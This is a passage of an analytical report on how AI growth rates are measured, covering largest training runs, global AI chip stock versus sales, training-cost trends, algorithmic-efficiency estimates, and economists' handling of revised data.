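The number of models counted also depends on what qualifies as a new model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its base, DeepSeek-V3, as one model because R1 required no new pre-training. This rule avoids listing dozens of minor variants, but if post-training grows as large as pre-training, it would also leave out some of the largest new training jobs.

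### No new record since July 2025

Grok 4 had the highest of Epoch AI's training compute estimates in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the estimate as background to a forecasting question. Copies of Epoch AI's summary from July and September 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The dashboard that Epoch AI updated in November 2026 does not list a largest run.

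The summary may be out of date. Its September copy said the database had "3,200+" models, although the database had passed 3,500 in June. But other sources don't offer a newer record either. Costa found no public compute figure for any closed model released in 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, also reports difficulty finding reliable estimates for recent models.

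The lack of a new record could mean that developers have trained larger models without disclosing their size, or that growth in the largest training runs has slowed. Both explanations are plausible, and the evidence for a slowdown is strongest for the period before Grok 4.

### GPT-5 and the case for a slowdown

In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it gave no figure for GPT-5 and called the exact numbers uncertain. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, according to Transformer.

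Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. In its illustration, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar overall performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with a much smaller training run.

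Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the experiments needed to apply the same techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Reasoning techniques need a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially from Anthropic in coding. This explanation is informed speculation, but it fits the growth in OpenAI's compute budget for research and development, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That growth also means that a smaller final run didn't imply that the company was using less compute overall.

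GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models took less than three times GPT-4's compute, which means growth of at most about 1.6x/year. The compute of the largest runs grew much faster, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, or 3.9x/year, according to Epoch AI's estimates. So before the summer of 2025, growth in training compute slowed for the best-performing models but not for the largest runs. Epoch AI's trend for frontier models selects them by compute rather than performance, so it would have missed most of that slowdown.

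Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would need bigger runs again once post-training was no longer a small part of the budget. It said a shortage of good training data or suitable reinforcement learning tasks might prevent this. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch AI's summary later that month still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

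### The case for missing data

Developers had enough hardware to exceed Grok 4's training compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when the chips in operation worldwide were equivalent to roughly 12 to 16 million H100s. The three companies' share was therefore equivalent to over three million H100s. Training on 200,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization would use 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

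Having enough compute for a large training run doesn't prove that a developer did one, because most of a developer's compute goes to other work. Even with cluster size, duration and price all at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI also found that final training runs accounted for a minority of such spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use. Those totals only set an upper limit on the size of a training run.

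Missing figures could bias the trend in either direction. If the undisclosed models are the biggest ones, the measured growth rate is too low. But Epoch AI could estimate the compute of Grok 3 and Grok 4 because xAI has talked publicly about its training runs. If other developers disclosed nothing about smaller training runs, comparable to GPT-5's, the known list would contain too many unusually large runs and exaggerate growth.

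Missing data is still the better explanation for the period after July 2025. The absence of a new record would be good evidence of a slowdown only if a new record were likely to become public, and for closed models in 2026 it wasn't. The data are compatible both with continued growth of 5x/year and with a largest run that used only slightly more compute than Grok 4, so this explanation doesn't make continued growth likely.

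### What developers would have to publish

One credible figure above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from any developer would show that the record had risen. Showing that it hadn't would require every developer with enough chips to publish an upper limit for its largest run, because a single undisclosed model could be bigger than all the rest. A statement that a model exceeds a legal threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't help, because that threshold is only a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

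Epoch AI could rate its estimate of a model's training compute "confident" if the developer disclosed the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the number format, without revealing the model's design. This would hold even if Epoch had to assume the utilization. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 would require OpenAI to publish these details for both models, with separate chip-hours for pre-training, for post-training and for generating data with other models.

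## The world's stock of AI chips: from Nvidia alone to all makers

AI chips are easier to count than training runs, because chip companies report revenue every quarter while AI developers can keep their largest runs secret. Even so, the published growth rate has changed a lot. Epoch AI's trends dashboard once gave growth in the computing power of Nvidia's chips as 2.3x/year, a doubling every 10 months, with a 90% interval of 2.2x to 2.5x. It later gave 3.4x/year for all AI chips, a doubling every 6.8 months, with an interval of 3.2x to 3.7x. The two figures measure different things over different years, so the higher one doesn't show that chip growth had sped up or that other makers were growing much faster than Nvidia.

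### The stock of Nvidia chips

Epoch AI explained the 2.3x figure in early 2025, using data up to the end of 2024. It wanted to estimate the total peak speed of all working Nvidia data center chips, but Nvidia doesn't regularly report how many of each type it sells. Epoch AI started with a list of known AI clusters to see which chips entered service each quarter. It multiplied the number of each type by its price, assuming that prices fall 30% a year after launch, and compared the total with Nvidia's data center revenue. The known clusters accounted for only about 20% of that revenue, so Epoch AI scaled up the chip counts to match it, assuming that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips.

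It then multiplied the number of chips of each type by their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, and removed chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years. The remaining stock reached 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Growth was still 2.3x/year with an assumed average life of three or nine years, because recent chips make up most of a fast-growing stock.

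Epoch AI left TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, out of its earlier estimates and warned that they might provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. It later estimated that TPUs delivered from late 2022 to the end of 2024 came to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of what Nvidia sold from early 2022.

### Sales by five makers

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced a database of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, totaling more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January. On 9 January, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months.

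Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The older estimates used 16-bit numbers, but this should matter little, since halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. The more important differences are that the database counts chips when they are sold or delivered, rather than when they start running, and doesn't remove retired chips.

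Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases its estimates for Nvidia on the company's revenue from computing hardware. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each part by an average price. If Nvidia earned $20 billion from H100s in a quarter of 2024, for example, Epoch AI's price range of $25,000 to $32,000 would give 625,000 to 800,000 chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on these estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The check isn't fully independent, because fixing a bug would later have pushed Epoch AI's Hopper count further above Huang's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions.

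The other makers disclose less than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPU purchases using the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges TPU production, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon.

These estimates changed soon after publication. In late January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mainly because it now assumed a faster switch to newer TPU models. In March it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. The first revision added roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents and the second removed about 0.7 million, so the makers' shares changed but the world total barely did.

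### From 2.3x to 3.3x, one change at a time

Epoch AI calculated a growth rate of 3.3x/year for all makers since 2022, close to the dashboard's 3.4x. It described this as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend line to the computing power sold in each quarter.

Sales can grow much faster than the stock. Suppose the world has 100 chips and chipmakers sell 50, 150 and 450 more over the next three years. Sales triple every year, but the stock rises to 150, 300 and 750, growing 1.5x, 2x and 2.5x. If sales kept tripling, growth in the stock would gradually approach 3x/year.

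The table goes from the older figure towards the newer one, changing one thing at a time. The first row is Epoch AI's published result, and the others come from refitting or combining the data in its two tables. (The rates for stocks since 2021 compare only the start and the end of the period.)

| Quantity | Period | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stock, older estimates | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3x/year |
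| Nvidia stock, older estimates | end of 2021 to end of 2024 | 2.3x/year |
| Nvidia stock, with newer sales estimates | end of 2021 to end of 2024 | 2.5x/year |
| Nvidia sales per quarter | Q2 2022 to Q4 2024 | 3.6x/year |
| Nvidia sales per quarter | Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.3x/year |
| All makers' sales per quarter | Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9x/year |
| The same, with incomplete quarters at both ends | Q1 2022 to Q4 2025 | 3.4x/year |

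Switching from the stock to quarterly sales has the largest effect on the growth rate. It raises the rate from 2.5x to 3.6x a year for the same company, using the same sales estimates and nearly the same years. Up to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's quarterly sales alone give 3.3x a year, so a figure that high can be reached without counting other makers' chips.

The last row probably explains why Epoch AI reported 3.3x rather than 3.9x. Its Nvidia data end on 26 October 2025, so the final quarter includes less than four weeks of Nvidia's sales. Treating it as a full quarter makes sales appear to fall by 60%, which lowers the growth estimate and widens the interval. Epoch AI's interval of 2.7x to 4.1x is wide enough to suggest that it included this quarter. The remaining difference between 3.4x and 3.3x may come from the TPU revision, which came after the headline figure.

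### How much the added makers contributed

Adding the other makers raises the fitted rate from 3.3x to 3.9x, but much of that increase comes from missing earlier data. The database's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their first recorded quarter appears as new growth, even though these companies had sold AI chips before.

Epoch AI expected this to have little effect, because makers without earlier data accounted for less than 10% of chip production as of early 2024. Their share of cumulative production in its table is indeed 9%, partly because their earlier sales are missing. But the trend uses quarterly sales, and these makers supplied 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024.

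A fairer comparison uses only the seven full quarters from the start of 2024 to September 2025, for which the database covers all five makers. Over that period, Nvidia's quarterly sales and the total for all five both grew 2.7x/year. Counting the other four makers therefore raises sales by more than 60% over Nvidia's alone but doesn't change the growth rate. Their effect on growth before 2024 is unknown, because Epoch AI has no earlier estimates for three of them.

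### Different estimates for the same Nvidia chips

The two methods also give different estimates for Nvidia. The next table compares their estimates of the computing power added each year, in millions of H100-equivalents. The older estimates subtract failed chips. They also assume that chips are first used three months after sale, so the last column shifts the newer sales estimates three months later.

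| Year | Older estimate | Newer estimate, when sold | Newer estimate, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | 0.3 | incomplete |
| 2023 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Timing explains most of the difference in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2022, when the older estimate is about twice the newer one. Different prices are a likely reason. Nearly all the computing power added in 2022 came from Nvidia's A100 generation, launched in 2020. The older estimate fits Nvidia's revenue only if the average A100 sold for about $7,000, while the newer data use $12,000. The lower starting point in 2022 makes later growth look faster, but it raises the growth rate of the stock only from 2.3x to 2.5x.

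### A real surge and a convenient starting point

Some of the fast growth was real. Nvidia's reported revenue from computing hardware grew 3.4x, from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year, and then 2.6x, to $102.3 billion, the year after. These growth rates don't count any gain in computing power per dollar.

The newer series starts just before this surge, so the surge strongly affects its slope. The older series includes three years of steadier growth and adds the new sales to a stock that already existed. Restricting the older series to the years from the end of 2021 doesn't raise its growth rate, because the stock grew only 1.7x in 2023, before many of the new H100s had entered service, and then 2.7x in 2024.

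Epoch AI's data don't show exactly how much of the increase from 2.3x to 3.4x came from adding makers, from changing the period and from faster real growth. The newer sales estimates don't go back to 2019, and the older ones stop in 2024. The effects also overlap, since changing the period matters only because growth varied from year to year. But the change from stock to sales is enough by itself to account for an increase of about this size.

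### Why the intervals need not overlap

The 90% interval of 2.2x to 2.5x is for the stock of one company's chips since 2019, while the interval of 3.2x to 3.7x is for all makers' chips over a more recent period. If both were estimates of the same quantity, the lack of overlap would mean that at least one was probably wrong or had understated its uncertainty. But growth rates of different quantities can differ without any error. In the example with 100 chips, sales triple in the year the stock doubles, even though every number is known exactly.

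Epoch AI's interval for the Nvidia stock comes from a bootstrap of its list of clusters, so it doesn't account for errors in the method. When Epoch AI added up the data by year instead of by quarter, the growth rate fell to 2.1x, which is outside the interval.

The dashboard's interval for all makers is also much narrower than the 2.7x to 4.1x that Epoch AI gave for quarterly sales, so it probably comes from a different calculation. It may come from a line fitted to cumulative sales, which are smoother than quarterly sales. In Epoch AI's table, cumulative sales grew about 3.5x/year from the start of 2024 to September 2025.

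### What the headline numbers suggest

Nvidia's share of quarterly sales barely changed, from 62% at the start of 2024 to 61% in the third quarter of 2025. Taking 2.3x as Nvidia's annual growth and 3.4x as the world's would wrongly imply a steep fall. If Nvidia had 60% of the total, the other makers would have to grow about 5x/year, and Nvidia's share would drop to 41% within a year.

Growth hardly accelerated between the two publications, so acceleration explains little of the difference between their headlines. Nvidia's quarterly sales grew 2.8x over 2024 and 2.9x in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Growth had been much faster in 2023, before either headline appeared.

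By autumn 2026 the published rate had fallen again. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5x/year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. The headline, dated 29 October in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that "new" capacity is doubling every 9 months. The addition of "new" makes it clear that the figure describes sales. Most of the drop from 3.3x comes from measuring growth from 2024, since the data published in January already gave 2.7x/year from that starting point.

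The rest could be a real slowdown, but the set of makers had changed again. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) still listed five makers in May 2026, and by July Epoch AI had added the Chinese company Cambricon. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin.

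Whether the stock or sales grows faster can also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the world's stock at about 3x in 2025, and growth in newly installed computing power at 2.7x. When sales growth slows after a surge, the stock can keep growing faster than sales for a while. Forecasters of "AI computing capacity" therefore have to specify whether they mean the stock or sales. Over three years, growth of 3.4x/year gives 2.5 times as much as growth of 2.5x/year from the same starting point.

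## Training cost and algorithmic efficiency: estimates built on other estimates

Two widely cited growth rates are based on Epoch AI's list of AI models and their estimated training compute. The first is growth in the cost of training a frontier model, about 2.4x per year since 2016. The second is growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured by the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Published estimates range from about 3x to 60x per year. Any errors in the list or the compute estimates carry over into both rates, which also depend on further assumptions, for example about chip prices or benchmark scores.

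### Pricing a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, priced models that were among the ten largest at release, from October 2015 to the end of 2023. Their preferred method charges each training run for the value its chips lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve on them per dollar, which is r = 0.14 OOM/year, or about 28% a year. If P is the price of a chip with its share of the servers and network, and a is its age in years when training starts, then

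value at start = P × 10^(−r × a)

hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A chip that cost $30,000 a year ago is worth about $21,700 and loses $0.80 an hour, so a million chip-hours cost $800,000.

Developers often don't publish chip-hours, but researchers can estimate them by dividing a model's estimated training compute by the speed its chips achieved. If the compute estimate is twice too high, the cost estimate will be too. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues also had to estimate their price. They took the geometric mean of the manufacturing cost (a low estimate) and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip (a high one). For the TPU v4 these were about $2,200 and $12,100, which gives roughly $5,200. They thought their cost estimate for a single model was accurate within a factor of three or four if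 it was trained on GPUs, such as Nvidia's chips, and a factor of five if it was trained on TPUs.

A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider. This gave costs about twice as high on average but nearly the same growth rate (2.6x per year instead of 2.4x). The agreement suggests that the choice of prices has little effect on the trend, but it doesn't test the compute estimates, because both methods use the same chip-hours.

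Published costs are a better test, but they are rare. Meta's training log for its language model OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the preferred method $0.7 million.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models, including experiments, failed runs and staff. They assumed total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Staff costs, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total. For GPT-4, hardware cost $90 million over the whole project, while the final run cost $40 million, including electricity. A forecast about "the cost of training GPT-4" therefore has to specify which costs count.

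### What changed the cost trend

The first version of the paper gave the growth rate as 2.4x/year, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. A later version by Cottier and colleagues gives the same rate with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. The new interval is narrower only because of the lower confidence level. At 95% it would be about 1.9x to 3.1x, slightly wider than before. The later version has 41 models instead of 45 and leaves out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list, because including them would count some costs twice.

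Epoch AI's older *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found quite different rates. It combined compute estimates with the general trend in how much computing a dollar buys. Costs grew 3.1x/year for 124 systems of all sizes, but only 1.6x/year for large-scale systems since September 2015. The choice of models and years made almost all of that difference, since the prices came from the same source.

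Epoch AI's page about training costs still gives a growth rate of 2.4x/year, but its table now includes models up to Grok 4, which Epoch estimates cost $500 million to train. Refitting the trend to the table's data up to different cutoff dates shows how much the newer models change the growth rate.

| Data | Models | Period | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 124 of all sizes | 2009 to 2022 | 3.1x/year (90%: 2.3x to 3.6x) |
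| 2023 study | large-scale only | Sept 2015 to 2022 | 1.6x/year (90%: 1.3x to 2.5x) |
| Cottier and colleagues, first version | 45 | Oct 2015 to Dec 2023 | 2.4x/year (95%: 2.0x to 3.1x) |
| Cottier and colleagues, later version | 41 | Oct 2015 to Dec 2023 | 2.4x/year (90%: 2.0x to 2.9x) |
| Current table, refitted | 43 | Sept 2016 to June 2022 | 1.8x/year |
| Current table, refitted | 51 | Sept 2016 to Dec 2023 | 2.4x/year |
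| Current table, refitted | 59 | Sept 2016 to July 2025 | 2.75x/year |

If the current table stopped in June 2022, it would show costs growing 1.8x/year, close to the 1.6x that Epoch AI had found for large-scale systems. The new prices, the top-ten rule and revised compute values therefore explain only a small part of the rise to 2.4x. Most of it comes from eight models released between November 2022 and December 2023, above all GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If the cost estimates for these models are roughly right, developers did start spending more.

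Price assumptions matter most for TPUs. When Cottier and colleagues left out every model trained on TPUs, the growth rate of training cost rose to about 3x/year. But this also removed almost half the models, so the increase isn't purely an effect of prices. Changing the rate at which chips lose value to 0.10 or 0.18 OOM/year moved the average cost by 10–15% without significantly changing its growth rate.

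The eight models added since the end of 2023 raise the rate again, to 2.75x/year, or a doubling every 8.2 months. This might explain a mismatch on Epoch AI's page for Cottier and Rahman (2024). In a copy from April 2026, the title is *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, but the text gives growth of 2.4x/year, which is a doubling every nine and a half months. Perhaps someone updated the title and not the text.

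Cottier and colleagues had extrapolated from GPT-4 that the most expensive model would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. That implies about $300 million for the most expensive model of July 2025, and Grok 4's estimated cost was higher. However, that figure depends on Epoch AI's rough estimate of how many chip-hours xAI used, and the table has no entry for Grok 3 or GPT-4.5. Without Grok 4, the fitted rate is 2.6x/year.

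### Old costs beside new compute values

Some rows in the cost table seem to combine estimates from different dates or with different definitions. The table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and $600,000. It lists AlphaStar, which DeepMind released two years later, at 170 times as much compute and a sixth of the cost. AlphaGo Zero's cost would look much less odd beside the older compute value of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

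Epoch AI may have lowered the compute value without recalculating the cost. Or the cost may include the chips that played the simulated games, while the compute value leaves them out. Including them would be defensible, since DeepMind had to pay for those chips, but the cost and compute columns would then cover different things. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master raises cost growth from 2.75x to 3.0x/year, even though their revised compute values make them unremarkable in the compute trend.

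FLAN 137B appears to have cost $200,000, while Google's PaLM cost $3 million and used only a quarter more compute. FLAN is a fine-tuned version of an earlier Google model, and its compute value probably includes the base model's training, while its cost probably doesn't. Dividing cost by compute to find the price of compute will therefore give strange results for such models.

### How a compute error changes measured efficiency

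Efficiency estimates depend on compute values even more directly. If an older model needed F₁ FLOP, and a model released n years later reaches the same performance with F₂ FLOP, efficiency has grown by

(F₁ / F₂)^(1/n) per year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a year later another developer matches its performance with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows what happens if a researcher overstates one or both values twofold.

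| Overstated value | Older model (FLOP) | Newer model (FLOP) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4x |
| Newer model | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2x |
| Older model | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8x |
| Both | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4x |

Overstating the newer model's compute by a factor of two halves the estimated efficiency gain. A true gain of 16x would appear as 8x, and if the models were two years apart, the estimated annual gain would fall from 4x to 2.8x. An error that changes both models' compute estimates by the same factor cancels out.

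Undercounting the newer model's compute has the opposite effect, and distillation makes this likely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This appears to be an efficiency gain of over thirtyfold only because the count leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

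Imputed estimates can't measure efficiency at all, because they count better methods as extra compute.

Forecasters often multiply compute growth by efficiency growth to get growth in "effective compute", the amount of compute that would have been needed without the better methods. If compute grows 5x/year, efficiency growth of 3x gives 15x/year and efficiency growth of 10x gives 50x/year. Overstating the newest model's compute makes compute growth too high and efficiency growth too low by the same factor, so the product is still right. These errors cancel only if both rates use the same compute values, which isn't the case when a forecaster combines today's compute trend with an efficiency rate fitted to an older vintage of the data.

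### Three estimates, from 3x to 60x

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to parameter count, amount of training data and release date. They found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

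That headline figure still stands after two revisions. Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code that had little effect, and a recalculation with updated data widened the 95% interval to 1.5x–64x. Whitfill also objected, more seriously, that the statistical model assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho acknowledged in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

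Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different measure of performance. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × ln F + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained by a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x/year.

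The result is very sensitive to k. A lower k means extra compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Llama 2 gives k = 0.20 and efficiency growth of 4x/year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and 20x/year. With sampling error included, the range is 1x to 50x/year. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, using compute values from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, it fits a line to the compute of the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope is 16x per year,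 and an average with subjective weights is 57x, rounded to 60x in the title.

The weighted average depends heavily on the slope at a score of 45, where six models released within seven months give 30,000x per year. Without that level, the average falls to 25x per year but the median barely changes, so the median of 16x per year is the better summary of these data.

The line for that level starts with Grok 3, whose compute was unusually high. In a comment on MIRI's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the results. The post's author reran the analysis without them and got 44x for the weighted average and 16x for the median, and Shah withdrew the claim. But the author also noted that OpenAI's o1 had probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Because o1 had no good compute estimate, it wasn't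 in the data, so the line started too high and distorted the measured efficiency.

Short periods make such errors worse. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and, according to Ho and colleagues, about a fifth of the training compute. If that figure is taken at face value, efficiency improved fivefold in a month, which compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million times, over a year.

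### Which differences are real disagreements

Much of the gap between 3x and 60x comes from how each estimate defines progress. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing model. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's output and already know the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier is how much better methods improve the best models at a given amount of compute. This is harder to measure, because nobody trained a huge model with the methods of 2012. The 2024 paper also covers only pre-training, while the MIRI estimate includes gains from post-training.

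Shah and the MIRI author disagreed less than their argument suggested. Both thought 3x/year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress. The MIRI author expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shah predicted that a year later, the smallest training run to reach 65 would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 13 times less. Shah also thought that benchmark scores exaggerate catch-up progress, since developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

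Definitions don't explain everything, though. Ho and colleagues tried several methods on much the same data and got very different rates.

| Method in the Rosetta Stone paper | Efficiency growth |
|---|---|
| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7x/year (1.1x to 6.5x) |
| k from Llama families, distilled models excluded | 6x/year (1x to 50x) |
| Models of similar capability compared directly | about 10x/year (2x to 400x) |
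| Regression on compute and release date | 20x/year (7x to 40x) |

We can't tell from the evidence which is right, because newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods. The first estimation method attributes some of the progress from better methods to compute, so its rate is probably too low. Because that rate is close to the 2024 paper's 3x/year, the rise from 3x to 6x isn't good evidence that progress sped up after 2023.

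### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates also assume, perhaps wrongly, that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with older and newer designs. Compared with the LSTM, the design that preceded the transformer, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

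If the advantage of newer methods keeps growing with scale, developers can gain efficiency by training larger models with methods they already have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain of about 3,360x over roughly a decade for models at the 2023 frontier, or 2.2x per year. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be only 20x, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain at the frontier, measured in orders of magnitude. These figures are suggestive at best, because they come from experiments with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated by five orders of magnitude. But if they are even partly right, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow efficiency growth, so forecasters shouldn't treat the two rates as independent.

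In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's personal best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x/year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Other authors still use older rates. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) takes its historical rate from Hernandez and Brown, who found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or 1.7x/year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a study from 2024. Over three years, growth of 1.7x/year reduces the compute needed for a given performance about fivefold, while 10x/year reduces it a thousandfold.

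## How economists score forecasts of figures that are later revised

Economists have dealt with revised figures for much longer than AI forecasters have. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic growth about a month after the quarter ends, before all the data have arrived. It revises the estimate over the next two months, and again in later years as tax returns and business surveys come in. Roughly every five years it overhauls the whole series.

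The revisions are large. According to *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, early and final estimates of quarterly growth differed by 1.6 percentage points on average between 1974 and 1984, when growth itself averaged 2.9% a year. (GNP, or gross national product, was the headline measure of US output until GDP replaced it in the early 1990s.)

### Vintages and the real-time data set

To score old forecasts fairly, economists also need the figures as they were published at the time. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a collection of such snapshots, called vintages, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. There is one for the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The August 1968 vintage, for example, contains the output series from 1947 to mid-1968 as an economist could have seen it on 15 August 1968. Collecting the data took eight years, partly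 because old publications often reported revised figures without giving their release dates. The bank still adds to the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* every month, and for some variables it also lists the first, second and third releases separately.

Old vintages matter most when someone tests a new forecasting method on the past. If the tester cuts today's data off at the end of 1975, has the method forecast 1976, and repeats this for every later year, the method has an unfair advantage over the forecasts people made at the time, because today's figures for 1975 include corrections that nobody had in 1976. Croushore and Stark cite Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), who found that the index of leading indicators, which is supposed to signal turns in the economy early, predicted industrial production much worse in real time than it seemed to in the revised data.

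Croushore and Stark ran their own test with a simple method that forecasts the next year's output growth from growth in recent quarters. They ran it once with the vintage available at each date and once with the August 1999 vintage throughout. They tried three options for which figures to treat as the actual outcome. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

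| Figures treated as the outcome | Forecasts from real-time data | Forecasts from August 1999 data |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last vintage before the next overhaul | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| August 1999 vintage | 2.38 | 2.40 |

The revised data gave the method no advantage in this test. The differences between the two columns are not statistically significant, although they reached about 0.2 points within some five-year periods. The choice of outcome mattered more, changing the error from 2.4 to 2.8 points. Croushore and Stark suspected that other methods would be more sensitive to the vintage of the data. A year later, Stark and Croushore (2002) warned in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* that testing with the latest data can make errors look deceptively low.

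### One growth rate in four vintages

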